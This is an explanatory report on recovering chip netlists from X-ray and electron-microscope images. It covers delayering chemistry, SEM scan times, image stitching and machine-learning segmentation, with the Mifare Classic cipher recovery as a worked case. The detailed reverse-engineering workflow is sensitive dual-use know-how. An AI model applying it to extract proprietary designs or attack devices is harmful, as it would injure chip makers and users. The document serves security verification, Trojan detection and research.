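# Reconstructing chip netlists from X-ray and electron-microscope images

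## What a netlist is and how one is recovered from a chip

A netlist lists the logic gates in a digital circuit and the connections between them. A logic gate computes a very small function. A NAND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 0 only if both are 1. The netlist also includes memory elements, mostly flip-flops, which each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next. Designers generate a netlist for almost every digital chip, but buyers rarely see it.

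A buyer can still recover the netlist, in principle, because every gate is a patch of silicon and every connection is a piece of metal. The usual way is to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under a microscope, and trace the circuit through the photographs. Engineers call this hardware reverse engineering. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, lists uses that include finding security flaws, counterfeit parts and hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuitry). The same skills can also be used to steal a design or attack a device.

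### The structure of a chip

A transistor on a chip is a switch. It forms wherever a strip of polysilicon, a type of silicon also used for short-range wiring, crosses a region of silicon with added impurities. The voltage on the strip turns the switch on or off. Most logic combines NMOS transistors, which turn on when that voltage is high, with PMOS transistors, which turn on when it is low.

*Standard cells* (Ken Shirriff, 2024) shows how four transistors make a NAND gate in Intel's original Pentium processor of 1993. Two PMOS transistors are connected in parallel between the power supply and the output, and two NMOS transistors are connected in series between the output and ground. If both inputs are high, both NMOS transistors conduct and the output drops to 0. If either input is low, the path to ground breaks, at least one PMOS transistor conducts, and the output rises to 1.

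Designers take that gate from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for one gate or storage element each. The cells share a fixed height and vary in width, so software can line them up in rows. One example is the SkyWater PDK's *sky130_fd_sc_hd__nand2*, a two-input NAND from an open library, with inputs A and B, an output Y and four alternative layouts. This repetition helps anyone reading the chip later, because once they recognise one cell they can find all its copies. The copies are not quite identical, though. Shirriff found three neighbouring NAND gates on the Pentium whose internal metal differed slightly because the wiring around them had to connect in different places.

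The wiring sits above the transistors in stacked layers of metal. A contact joins the lowest metal layer to the silicon or polysilicon, and a via joins one metal layer to the next. Wires in one layer mostly run at right angles to those in the next, so a signal can go up a layer or two, cross over other wires, and come back down. The Pentium had four metal layers and 3.3 million transistors, with features about 600 nanometres wide, just large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (2009), by Torrance and James of the commercial reverse-engineering firm Chipworks, reported chips with up to 12 metal layers and hundreds of millions of gates. Today's largest chips have billions of transistors.

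### From a line of code to silicon

Take a NAND gate that feeds a flip-flop. The designer starts with register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which describes behaviour and mentions no gates at all. In Verilog, a common language for it, one line is enough:

    always @(posedge clk) q <= ~(a & b);

Each time the clock signal rises, q takes the value "not (a and b)". A synthesis program then picks cells that behave this way. The open-source program Yosys comes with a worked example, *Mapping to cell libraries*, that uses a toy library of five cells, among them a NAND and a flip-flop called DFF. With those two cells the line of code becomes:

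    NAND g1 (.A(a), .B(b), .Y(n1));
    DFF  g2 (.C(clk), .D(n1), .Q(q));

These two entries are a complete netlist. The wire n1 runs from the output of the NAND to the data input of the flip-flop. The netlist of a large chip has the same form but far more entries.

Physical design then turns the netlist into geometry. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides it into five steps. Floorplanning assigns regions of the chip to the main blocks, and power planning lays down the supply grid. Placement gives every cell a position in a row. Clock-tree synthesis adds the buffers that carry the clock to every flip-flop, and routing draws the remaining wires. In the small example, n1 might become two vias joined by a short metal track. The result is a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, which contains the shapes for every layer. The factory makes its masks from that file and prints the shapes onto silicon,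 but not the names a, b and n1.

Before sending the layout file to the factory, designers check it with a program that extracts a netlist from the layout and compares it with the intended one. LibreLane's *Newcomers' Tutorial*, a guide to an open-source design flow, explains this check using a 32-bit multiplier. Its sample listing shows 64 inverters, 31 NAND gates, 64 flip-flops and 378 cells that do no computation and only keep the supply and the silicon at the right voltage. Software can therefore already turn clean polygons into a netlist if it knows the cell library. Most of the difficulty in reverse engineering is getting nearly clean polygons from images of the chip.

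### From silicon back to a netlist

The path backwards has five steps.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the sample | Packaged chips, usually several of the same kind | Bare chips with one layer after another exposed |
| Image it | Exposed layers | One large picture of each layer, all aligned |
| Recognise the features | Aligned pictures | Outlines of wires, vias and transistors, or positions of known cells |
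| Assemble the netlist | Outlines and positions | A netlist without names or structure |
| Interpret it | That netlist | An account of what the circuit does |

The boundaries between stages are a matter of convention. Karadağ and colleagues treat joining the images as a separate stage, while *I see an IC* (2024), a study of how people solve these problems, divides the process into only two steps, obtaining the netlist and understanding it.

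Preparation typically begins by dissolving the plastic package in acid. Laboratories often then cut straight through one chip to see the material and thickness of each layer. They strip other samples down to the layers they want, which is called delayering. Imaging produces thousands of small pictures per layer. Software stitches these together and aligns the layers so that each via sits on the wires it joins.

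In the small example, recognition would find two familiar cells at the bottom of the stack, a NAND and a flip-flop, and a strip of metal above them with a via at each end. Assembly would then follow the metal from one cell to the other and record a connection. If the cells were unfamiliar, engineers would have to work out each one's function from its transistors. The result should match the two-line netlist above, except that the gates and wires are labeled with arbitrary numbers. Missing even one via would make the netlist wrong, because the NAND would appear to drive nothing. Torrance and James describe simple checks that catch some of these mistakes, such as searching for wires that lead nowhere and outputs that are shorted together.

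*CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on reverse engineering, calls the result a "flat netlist", meaning one undivided mass of gates. Interpretation has to restore the divisions. Shirriff did this by hand in 2021 for a small block of a 1993 network chip, as described in *Reverse-engineering the standard-cell logic inside a vintage IBM chip*. He identified five types of cell, labelled every cell in the block and traced the wires. A group of six NAND gates appeared four times. He eventually recognised the group as a textbook flip-flop, wired to flip on every clock pulse, which halves the clock's frequency. Four of them in a row divide it by 16. A netlist like that doesn't label these gates as a counter, so identifying it took somebody who had seen such circuits before.

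### The Mifare Classic cipher

An early public demonstration of the whole process used the Mifare Classic, a contactless card used for London's Oyster tickets and many door locks. The manufacturer, NXP, had sold over a billion of the cards and kept their encryption algorithm secret for 14 years. Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered the algorithm from photographs of the chip, as described in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008). Members of the group had announced the result at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, on 28 December 2007, according to the University of Virginia's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008).

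The group used modest equipment. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took about half an hour, and removed the chip's six layers with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion. They took the pictures through an ordinary optical microscope at 500x magnification. The chip measures about a square millimetre, and the slightest tilt during polishing cut through several layers at once. The group accepted this and assembled the image of each layer from several sets of pictures, using free software made for panorama photographs.

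The chip has several thousand gates but only about 70 types of gate. Once the group had marked one gate of a type, a program found the others of that type by comparing image patches, and it covered the whole chip in under ten minutes. The group then looked only for the cipher. They expected it to have a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, and they found these in a corner of the chip. They traced the wires there largely by hand and caught their errors with repeated checks and statistical tests.

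Because the group had skipped the control logic, the netlist did not show which data entered the cipher or in what order. They worked that out from the radio traffic between card and reader. The cipher was weak enough that an array of 64 reprogrammable chips could try every possible key in under 50 minutes. When researchers at Radboud University prepared a separate paper on the card, NXP sought an injunction. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* records that a judge ruled against the company in July 2008.

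Nohl and colleagues concluded that the method would also work on large chips, a bold conclusion to draw from one tiny chip with no protection against reverse engineering. They later wrote scripts to trace wires automatically, which got over 95% of the metal connections right in tests they called preliminary. At 95% accuracy, somebody would have to find and fix 50,000 errors on a chip with a million connections.

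### Three different tasks

"Verifying" a chip can refer to quite different tasks. The Mifare group had photographs but no drawings, so they had to recover an unknown netlist, or at least the part they cared about.

An inspector who has the layout file has an easier job, because they can overlay the images on it and look for differences without knowing what any gate does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a harder variant, "hardware design attestation", among the open problems for agreements between rival states. In this variant, the inspector has a scanned layout and the source code and must decide whether they match. This is harder because synthesis and physical design can turn the same code into many different valid layouts.

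Neither comparison shows whether the design itself is benign. In the Mifare Classic, for example, the faults were in the design, which used a short key and a random-number generator that restarted from the same state each time the card powered up. Nothing suggests that the factory departed from NXP's drawings, so a comparison with the layout file would presumably have found nothing wrong. Finding such faults requires analyzing the netlist or the code, which someone who already has those files can do without a microscope. A buyer who distrusts the maker therefore needs assurance both that the design is harmless and that the chip matches it. If the maker will not hand over the design, the buyer has to recover the netlist from the chip and analyze it.

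### Destructive, non-destructive and in-situ inspection

Delayering, the standard example of destructive inspection, ruins the chip. The hardware designer Andrew Huang points out in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* (2024) that it can therefore never verify the chip somebody wants to use. It yields excellent pictures of a sample, but any conclusion about other chips assumes they are the same as the sample.

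Non-destructive inspection leaves the chip intact. X-ray ptychography, which computes a three-dimensional image from many overlapping diffraction patterns, is non-destructive, but the chip has to be taken to one of a few physics laboratories. In-situ inspection is non-destructive inspection with the chip still on its circuit board. Huang's in-situ method shines infrared light through the back of the silicon, which is transparent at those wavelengths. It resolves much less detail than an electron microscope and reveals little of the upper wiring. Electrical tests through a scan chain, built-in test wiring that loads and reads the chip's registers, can also run in place, but their results come from the circuit under suspicion.

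### Who does this work

Much chip reverse engineering is commercial. Torrance and James sorted their customers into those who wanted technical information, usually about a competitor's product, and those who wanted evidence about patents. Some clients need to replace obsolete parts in aircraft or nuclear reactors. Others, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Detectives*, want to trace the cause of a device failure. Dick James, in a later article for the reverse-engineering firm TechInsights, adds security concerns and counterfeit parts to the list. US law explicitly permits the reverse engineering of chips for teaching, analysis and evaluation.

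Government agencies and defence contractors are the other main users, partly because the equipment can cost millions of dollars. University researchers publish most of the public research, and they work on older chips. Karadağ and colleagues found that papers on chip imaging mostly concern manufacturing generations from 180 down to 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four dealt with 22 nanometres or below. James describes a commercial workflow meant for the 5-nanometre generation and beyond. The published research probably understates what the best laboratories can do, but it is hard to know by how much because their tools and data are proprietary. Karadağ and colleagues note that even a government agency that hires one of these laboratories has to take the results on trust.

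## Removing the layers and photographing them with electron microscopes

The Mifare group removed layers with sandpaper and photographed six of them through an ordinary microscope. These methods would fail on a recent chip, whose wires are far narrower than the wavelength of light and whose lowest layers can be thinner than a single polishing grain. Laboratories photograph such chips with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which builds an image by sweeping a beam of electrons over a surface. They still polish, but they remove the thinnest layers with chemicals and beams of ions, which are electrically charged atoms.

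Acid is enough to open a plastic package, but a processor may also need drilling or milling. For *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), a study of the low-level code built into PC processors, researchers drilled off the heat sink before using fuming nitric acid. Some large packages hold several chips under one metal lid, and Karadağ and colleagues report that laboratories mill the lid away.

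### Taking off one layer at a time

Polishing wears the surface down with an abrasive. Wet etching dissolves one material with a liquid and leaves others. Plasma etching does much the same with a reactive gas, and ion milling fires ions at the surface to knock atoms off it. Laboratories combine these methods because the layers differ so much in thickness and material.

Patel, Baur and colleagues at Battelle, a US research contractor, used nearly all of them on one chip in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (2021). They wanted a single module, about 500 by 100 micrometres. It had 11 layers of metal, 10 of vias, and three more at the bottom for the contacts, the polysilicon and the silicon of the transistors.

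| Layers, from the top | Thickness (nm) | Narrowest feature (nm) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 11 (aluminium) | 2225 | 4000 | Polishing with diamond film |
| Metal 10 and 9 (copper) | 1200 | 800 | Polishing with silica particles |
| Metal 8 to 5 (copper) | 175 to 255 | 100 to 144 | Polishing with silica particles |
| Metal 4 to 1 (copper) | 136 to 175 | 70 to 100 | Polishing with a slurry made for copper |
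| Vias 9 to 2 | 115 to 1600 | 72 to 800 | Wet etching with ferric chloride |
| Vias 1 | 115 | 72 | Gas and ion beam from the back, then ferric chloride |
| Polysilicon and silicon | 65 to 80 | 40 to 150 | Gas and ion beam from the back |

The polishing method changed at metal 4 because the silica particles were 50 nanometres across and the wires were not much wider. Particles that size can block or break a feature. The soft copper also smeared sideways and bridged wires that should have been separate. In a recovered netlist, each smear would appear as a short circuit that the real chip does not have. The new slurry contained a chemical that balanced the removal of copper and insulator, which reduced the smearing.

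Ferric chloride dissolves copper but hardly affects the thin tantalum lining around it. It left a sheet of insulator with easily visible holes where the vias had been. This failed for the lowest vias because their layer was so thin that the holes barely stood out and the tungsten contacts underneath showed through. The team therefore turned the chip over and used a beam of xenon ions to remove about 50 nanometres at a time from the other side, imaging the surface with an SEM between steps.

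Alternating between milling and photographing like this is a form of ion-beam slicing, and some instruments do both in the same vacuum chamber. The method gives fine control over a small area. Patel and colleagues took 10 to 15 minutes per step for 50,000 square micrometres. At that rate, a single step across a square centimetre would take two to three weeks.

*Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance* (Douglass and Godin, 2023) argues for a much wider beam, 5 to 20 centimetres across, which covers the whole chip at once. The rates at which the beam removes different materials may differ by a factor of two, while with chemicals they can differ by several orders of magnitude. Douglass and Godin have a low opinion of polishing, but they work for Denton Vacuum, which sells broad-beam machines, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

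The operator also has to know when to stop. In Douglass and Godin's machine, a mass spectrometer identifies the atoms coming off the chip. The copper reading rises at each metal layer and falls between layers. To reach metal 5 on a chip with seven copper layers, Douglass and Godin would program the machine to stop at the third rise. But the reading averages everything under the beam, so the operator can't tell from it if one corner is already a layer deeper than the rest.

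### Keeping the surface level

According to *Homogenous Delayering* (2023), a presentation from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, layers on the newest chips are only tens of nanometres thick, and the laboratory has to remove them evenly across several millimetres. If a chip is a centimetre wide and a layer is 30 nanometres thick, a height difference of 30 nanometres between opposite edges means that the two edges show different layers. The same slope on a 100-metre football pitch would be a drop of 0.3 millimetres from end to end.

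Errors of a few nanometres cause subtler problems. If milling stops five nanometres early in one area, it leaves a film of the layer above. Leftover metal can join two wires, and leftover insulator makes wires look dimmer. If milling goes five nanometres too deep, the wires lose a sixth of their thickness and the layer below begins to show through. Either way, the same metal appears bright in one place and grey in another, which causes errors in software that separates metal from insulator by brightness. Larger height differences also put parts of the image out of focus. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes* describes the same problem in factory inspection.

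Polishing is especially likely to leave a chip uneven because the edges and corners wear faster than the middle. *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology* (2025) reports rounded corners and sloping surfaces on advanced chips, and describes combining polishing with a xenon ion beam to avoid them. Kim, Tsao and colleagues also used a xenon beam in *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device* (2021), because stopping on the right layer was too hard when polishing by hand.

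An analyst who needs only part of a chip can keep just that region flat while removing layers. The researchers in the microcode study did this for one block of memory. They estimated that a whole processor would need more controlled delayering and several months to photograph and process. Nobody can photograph a layer again after it is removed, so mistakes such as a speck of dust hiding a via are permanent. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

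### Working from the back

A laboratory that starts from the front of the chip removes the thick upper wiring first. Those layers tolerate imprecise removal, but the surface has been through a dozen or more rounds of it by the time the laboratory reaches the thin layers at the bottom. Starting from the back lets the laboratory reach the thin layers first. It must remove the bulk silicon underneath the transistors before anything is visible, but that silicon contains no wiring, so most of it can be removed quickly.

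*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that begins with grinding the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres. An SEM can then show areas with different added impurities, which helps to tell NMOS from PMOS transistors and power wires from ground. Next, xenon difluoride gas removes the remaining silicon and stops at the silicon oxide between the transistors. A beam of argon ions about 200 micrometres wide then scans over the whole chip. Water vapour on the surface evens out the rates at which the beam removes metal and oxide. Under the beam, the two materials give off ultraviolet light at different wavelengths, so detectors can track which one the beam is removing.

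Grinding the silicon down to a few micrometres requires a way to measure the remaining thickness. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) proposes using the electron microscope to do this. The thickness is calculated by comparing the microscope's image with a simulation of how deep its electrons penetrate silicon.

The results on the 10-nanometre chip were good but imperfect. Individual vias and wires were clear in the lowest layers. One layer further up, the wires were intact, but their brightness varied so much that DiBattista and colleagues thought conventional software might be unable to trace them and that AI was more promising. Some capacitors, which store charge, also wore away more slowly than their surroundings, leaving scraps of the layer above on them. The team proposes flooding the surface with electrons to stop charge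 from building up. Much of this work came out of RAVEN, a project funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

### How an electron microscope forms an image

When the beam hits the chip, some electrons bounce back out. Heavy atoms send back more of them than light atoms do, so copper looks bright against the insulator around it. The beam also knocks loose slower electrons, called secondary electrons, from just below the surface, which show the surface's shape better. According to Karadağ and colleagues, laboratories generally use the electrons that bounce back to image metal layers and the secondary electrons to image transistor gates.

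The microscope measures one point at a time, spending a period called the dwell time on each, and each point becomes a pixel. Electrons arrive at random, so two otherwise identical pixels rarely receive the same number. *Beam Cross Sections Create Mixtures* (2025) models this number as a Poisson variable whose mean is the arrival rate multiplied by the dwell time. The typical variation is the square root of the mean. At a mean of 100 electrons per pixel, it is 10 electrons, or 10%. Quadrupling the dwell time raises the mean to 400 and the variation to 20, or 5%, which halves the graininess of the image.

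Measurements agree with this. For *Secondary Electron Count Imaging in SEM* (2021), researchers imaged a piece of copper with dwell times from 0.44 to 28 microseconds and found that the signal-to-noise ratio rose in direct proportion. (Their ratio compares squared quantities, so it grows with the time itself and not with its square root.)

A stronger beam delivers electrons faster but is usually wider. *High-throughput SEM via multi-beam SEM applications in materials science* explains that repulsion between electrons and the optics needed for high current eventually blur the image. High currents can also damage the sample. Smaller pixels therefore require a narrower beam, which usually means less current and a longer dwell time on each of many more pixels.

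### How long a scan takes

For a microscope with one beam, the time for one layer is:

    scan time = (area / pixel area) × dwell time + overhead

At 10 nanometres per pixel, an image of a one-square-centimetre layer has a trillion pixels. With a dwell time of 1.5 microseconds per pixel, the beam takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days, to scan the layer. The scan takes just over four days with 20-nanometre pixels and more than two months with 5-nanometre pixels. Pixel size is the most important number to report with a scan time, because halving the pixel width quadruples the time. Even in the 17-day scan, a wire 20 nanometres wide is only two pixels across.

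Overhead includes moving the sample, refocusing and photographing the strips where neighbouring pictures overlap. The example needs about 60,000 pictures of 4096 by 4096 pixels. One second of moving and focusing for each would add 17 hours.

### Microscopes with many beams

Microscopes can get around the limit on current by using more beams. The German manufacturer Zeiss (2015) listed a microscope with 61 beams, a resolution of 4 nanometres and a top speed of 1.22 billion pixels per second. At that speed, the scanning in the example would take 14 minutes instead of 17 days.

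The gain comes partly from the extra beams and partly from spending less time on each pixel. At top speed, each beam spends about 50 nanoseconds on a pixel, a thirtieth of the 1.5 microseconds in the example. At 1.5 microseconds per pixel, the 61 beams would need almost seven hours. At the beam current that Zeiss listed, about 180 electrons land on a pixel in 50 nanoseconds, so chance alone makes the number vary by 7 or 8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the contrast in the layer, which depends on how well the layer was prepared. DiBattista and colleagues used a Zeiss multi-beam microscope and found that 10-nanometre chips were near the limit of its resolution, though they could still make out single vias.

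A later version with 331 beams photographed a piece of a graphics processor 252 micrometres across in 0.6 seconds, with 5-nanometre pixels. At such speeds, overhead takes more time than scanning. If a microscope photographs a square centimetre in fields 100 micrometres wide, it has to stop about 10,000 times. A one-second pause at each stop adds nearly three hours to the 14 minutes of scanning.

Baker and colleagues suggest saving more time by stripping identical chips to different layers and scanning them all at once. This would require more chips and microscopes, but it would also keep a mistake on one layer from ruining the next. They point out that machines for making chip masks already have 260,000 beams each. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a microscope, unlike a mask writer, also has to collect the electrons that come back and keep those from each beam separate.

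### Stitching the pictures and aligning the layers

Software has to join the pictures of a layer, called tiles, into one mosaic. *CRESS* mentions up to 1000 tiles, far fewer than the 60,000 in the example above. The software first compares the overlapping strips of neighbouring tiles and shifts one tile until the strips match. Each match is slightly off, and the errors add up across the mosaic. If every seam were wrong by one pixel in a random direction, the last tile in a row of 240 would typically be about 15 pixels out of place. Better programs therefore adjust many tiles together, so that the alignment at each seam has to agree with all the seams around it.

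In *Stitching IC Images*, Baumann, Bose and colleagues aimed to keep alignment errors below half the width of the smallest feature. Parallel wires 20 nanometres wide and 20 nanometres apart show why. If one tile is off by 10 nanometres, each wire still meets its own continuation over half its width. At 20 nanometres, it touches the corner of its own continuation and the corner of its neighbour's. At 40 nanometres, every wire lines up perfectly with a neighbour's continuation, which is the worst case because nothing in the image looks broken.

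Chips are full of repeated patterns, which make this error likely. *Automated analysis of the visual properties of superconducting detectors* (2025) describes an example from a different kind of device. A standard stitching program sometimes misplaced tiles, probably because the circuit had a repeating pattern and large blank areas. The defect-detection software could then mistake the bad seams for faults in the device. The researchers had to modify the stitching program even though each mosaic had only 20 tiles.

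More overlap gives the software more to compare, but the scan takes longer. The detector study used an overlap of 30%, which over a large area requires scanning about twice as many pixels as with no overlap. Chip analysts have usually used much less. *Stitching IC Images* puts the typical overlap at under 60 pixels in a 4096-pixel tile. This adds only about 3% more pixels, but the overlap is too small for ordinary panorama software.

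Software then aligns the finished mosaics by picking matching points in neighbouring layers and stretching one image until the points coincide. In the earlier example, the wire n1 joins a NAND gate to a flip-flop. If the image of the vias shifts sideways by one wire, the via from the NAND lands on the wire next to n1, and the recovered netlist connects the gate to the wrong part of the circuit. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers had used deep learning to align layers and to detect stitching errors, but not to do the stitching itself.

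### Three-dimensional transistors

The flat transistors described earlier look simple from above. Since about 2012, leading manufacturers have instead used FinFETs, in which the gate wraps over a thin upright fin of silicon. In the newer gate-all-around transistors, the gate completely surrounds the silicon, which often takes the form of several thin stacked sheets.

These parts overlap when seen from above. *Sub-Riemannian Snakes on the Projective Line Bundle* (2026), a mathematical paper on image analysis, uses an SEM image of a FinFET as a test case because lines running in one direction pass beneath lines running in the other. Its method treats a line's direction as an extra coordinate, so two lines that cross at the same point remain separate.

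DiBattista and colleagues work from the back of the chip, and the xenon difluoride they use to remove the bulk silicon also removes the fins, leaving the oxide that surrounded them. This may not matter much for a netlist, which requires the transistors' locations and connections but not the exact shape of each fin. It matters more to an inspector looking for a change inside a transistor, because the procedure destroys the evidence before detailed imaging begins. Gate-all-around transistors reached production around 2022, and Karadağ and colleagues found no published work on reverse engineering them.

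## Recognising wires, vias and gates with machine learning

After stitching and alignment, a laboratory has one large greyscale image of each layer. The image records only the brightness of each pixel, so software has to work out which pixels are metal, where the vias are, and which patches of silicon form which gates. According to Karadağ and colleagues, engineers once did this by crawling over printed photographs, and later by marking up digital ones. Growing transistor counts made both impractical. Research has since moved towards machine learning, although several older methods remain in use, sometimes as parts of newer ones.

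### One tile, step by step

Take the tile that shows n1, the wire between the NAND gate and the flip-flop in the earlier example. Suppose that each cell has its connection points in the first metal layer, and that a short track in the second layer joins them.

The software often begins by reducing noise, which it can do by averaging several pictures of the same spot or by replacing each pixel with a value based on its neighbours. It can also even out differences in brightness between tiles. A common filter replaces each pixel with the median of the three-by-three square around it, which removes isolated specks. But if the gap between two wires is only one pixel wide, six of the nine pixels in the square are metal, so the filter fills the gap and joins the wires. *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation* (2020) compared several filters on SEM images and reports that one of them merged metal features.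 Karadağ and colleagues found that noise reduction and brightness correction do not always improve the results.

The next step is segmentation, which sorts the pixels into classes, here metal and background. The simplest method is thresholding. If metal has a brightness of about 180 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the insulator about 60, the software can count every pixel above 120 as metal. This works unless the two ranges of brightness overlap, which can happen when milling is uneven.

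Vias usually appear as small bright dots. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, looked for them in images of four chips photographed from the back. For the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips they used thresholding followed by a search for circles, although this often produced false detections where the 65-nanometre images had bright blemishes. The 28-nanometre images were noisier and had less contrast. For these, the team lowered the brightness threshold gradually, so that bright regions appeared and then merged. A region that stays separate over a wide range of thresholds is much brighter than its immediate surroundings, and is identified as a via. This method needs no fixed threshold, but it takes more than ten times as long.

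Tracing the wires is easy if the segmentation is right. The software starts at one metal pixel, spreads to every connected metal pixel, and gives the whole patch a number. It then repeats this for the next patch. Each via joins the patch below it to the patch above.

Gates require a different approach. In template matching, the classical method, software slides a reference picture of each cell across the image and records where the match is close. The Mifare group found its gates this way. *CRESS* explains that without a cell library, software can group similar-looking cells, so that engineers need to work out each group's function only once. Another option is to recognise the individual transistors and their wiring, then compare the resulting small circuit with known ones. The four transistors of a NAND gate, for example, are connected in the same way whatever their exact shapes. On some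 chips, engineers may have to recover the entire circuit as transistors and group these into gates afterwards.

Some cells with different functions look alike, so even good images can lead to the wrong answer. Dorschel and colleagues reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and combined many copies to suppress noise. In all four chips, they still found pairs of cells that they could hardly tell apart, if at all. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. They caution that this result applies to the images they had, and that more sensitive imaging might separate some of the pairs. Confusing an inverter with a buffer flips a signal without changing any connection, and it also undermines later analysis. For example, *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) uses language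 models to turn netlists into readable code, but they can only recover the original design if the gate functions are right.

Finally, the software assembles the netlist. For the tile with n1, it might have the following:

    Metal 1:  wire 17 touches output Y of the NAND
              wire 23 touches input D of the flip-flop
    Metal 2:  wire 5
    Vias:     17 to 5, 23 to 5
    Result:   17, 5 and 23 are one connection, from Y to D

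Repeating this across the chip produces a graph in which the points are gates and the lines are connections.

### Neural networks and foundation models

Thresholding classifies each pixel separately, whereas a convolutional neural network also uses the surrounding pixels, much as a person uses the shape of the wire. The network passes small grids of numbers, called weights, over the image. Each grid responds to a simple pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns. Researchers train the network on images in which people have marked the metal, and the training software adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the marked version.

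The U-Net, a widely used network, came from biomedical imaging. It shrinks the image in stages to take in a wider area, then enlarges it again to give each pixel a probability of being metal. Direct links between the two halves preserve fine detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose.

A network trained on images of one chip may do badly on images of another if the materials, wire shapes or microscope settings differ. Unsupervised methods instead learn from images of the new chip, without labelled examples. Some still have settings that an engineer must adjust for each set of images.

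A foundation model is a network that has already learned from a huge variety of images. Meta's Segment Anything Model 2, or SAM2, outlines an object in an ordinary photograph when the user clicks on it. The part of SAM2 that extracts image features first learned by self-supervision, filling in hidden parts of pictures, so this stage needed no marked images. Researchers can then fine-tune SAM2 by training it further on a smaller set of marked chip images.

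Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *SAMSEM*, fine-tuned SAM2 to find wires. They had images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 200 down to 20 nanometres. As far as they know, nobody had previously used more than four chips. They do not name the chips, for legal reasons.

SAM2 works on images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, but an SEM image can measure 10,000 by 10,000. Shrinking the SEM images to fit made neighbouring wires merge. Cutting them into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and enlarging these kept the wires apart, but some patches lay almost entirely inside a broad wire or an empty area, where the model sometimes confused metal with background. The final system, SAMSEM, runs both methods, and a short program chooses between their outputs for each patch, partly by counting specks. If both outputs are full of specks, the program flags the patch for a person to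 check.

SAMSEM also replaces the user's click with five points. It uses thresholding to find the brightest areas, which are almost certainly metal, and places the points there. The threshold does not have to find all the metal, just enough to place the points.

### Why pixel accuracy misleads

Two common scores for these methods can be badly misleading for a circuit. Both compare a method's output, pixel by pixel, with a version that people have marked correctly. The first is the share of pixels that match. The second is the intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area that both versions mark as metal by the area that at least one of them marks as metal.

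In a patch of 512 by 512 pixels filled with parallel wires ten pixels wide and ten pixels apart, drawing every wire one pixel too wide on each side makes 10% of the pixels wrong and lowers the IoU to 83%. Every connection is still correct. If the software instead draws everything perfectly except for a one-pixel cut across a single wire, only ten of the 262,144 pixels are wrong and pixel accuracy is 99.996%, but the netlist has lost a connection.

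A more useful measure counts electrically significant difference (ESD) errors: broken wires, bridges between separate wires, missed wires, and detected wires that do not exist. Karadağ and colleagues recommend this measure but note that few researchers have adopted it.

Gehrmann and colleagues used it to compare SAMSEM with several other methods. They trained the models on seven chips, then tested them on 36,413 wires in other images of the same chips and on 15,153 wires in seven new chips.

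| Method | Familiar chips: pixel accuracy | Familiar chips: errors per 100 wires | New chips: pixel accuracy | New chips: errors per 100 wires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 97.2% | 0.72 | 95.9% | 5.53 |
| U-Net | 96.6% | 4.44 | 90.7% | 44.90 |
| DeepLabV3, another convolutional network | 96.1% | 6.01 | 90.4% | 24.77 |
| SAMIC, an earlier adaptation of Meta's model | 96.1% | 5.98 | 93.4% | 27.16 |
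| Unsupervised method by Rothaug and colleagues | 93.9% | 14.69 | 91.1% | 22.25 |

A model with higher pixel accuracy can still make more circuit errors. On familiar chips, SAMSEM and the U-Net differ by less than one percentage point in pixel accuracy, but the U-Net makes six times as many circuit errors. A version of SAMSEM that used only small patches had a pixel accuracy of 95.4%, lower than the U-Net's, but made fewer errors, at 0.78 per 100 wires.

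The unsupervised method makes the most errors on familiar chips but comes second on new ones. It had an advantage on the new chips because the team trained it on unmarked images of them, but trained the other models without any. Its test also differed slightly because it used small patches in which the same wire could appear several times.

Most of SAMSEM's gain over SAMIC seems to come from how much of Meta's model was retrained. SAMIC retrained only the part that draws the final outline. Gehrmann and colleagues tested SAM2 without any fine-tuning and got 75.6 errors per 100 wires. Retraining only the same part as SAMIC reduced this to 12.1, and retraining only the part that extracts features from the picture reduced it to 0.8. Features learned from photographs of people and animals were evidently a useful starting point, but not much use without retraining.

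The team also tried to train the model for connectivity directly. They could not use the ESD count because it does not change smoothly with the model's weights, so it cannot guide small adjustments to them. Instead they added a penalty based on topology, the mathematics of how shapes connect. The penalty compares the separate pieces and holes in the output with those in the correct version, matching them by position. For example, a bridge between two wires leaves one piece where there should be two. On familiar chips, the penalty reduced bridges from 211 to 146. On new chips it also reduced bridges, but breaks rose from 351 to 531 and total errors rose slightly.

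Some of the errors in these tests did not come from the model. On familiar chips, 92 of SAMSEM's 263 errors were in a single image, and the team traced these to an annotation that was misaligned with the image. Without that image's errors, the rate would be about 0.47 per 100 wires. On new chips, 12 of the 66 images contained at least nearly half of the errors. In several of these, dark halos surrounded the vias, or the delayering had torn out vias and wires. Better sample preparation might therefore reduce errors as much as a better model would.

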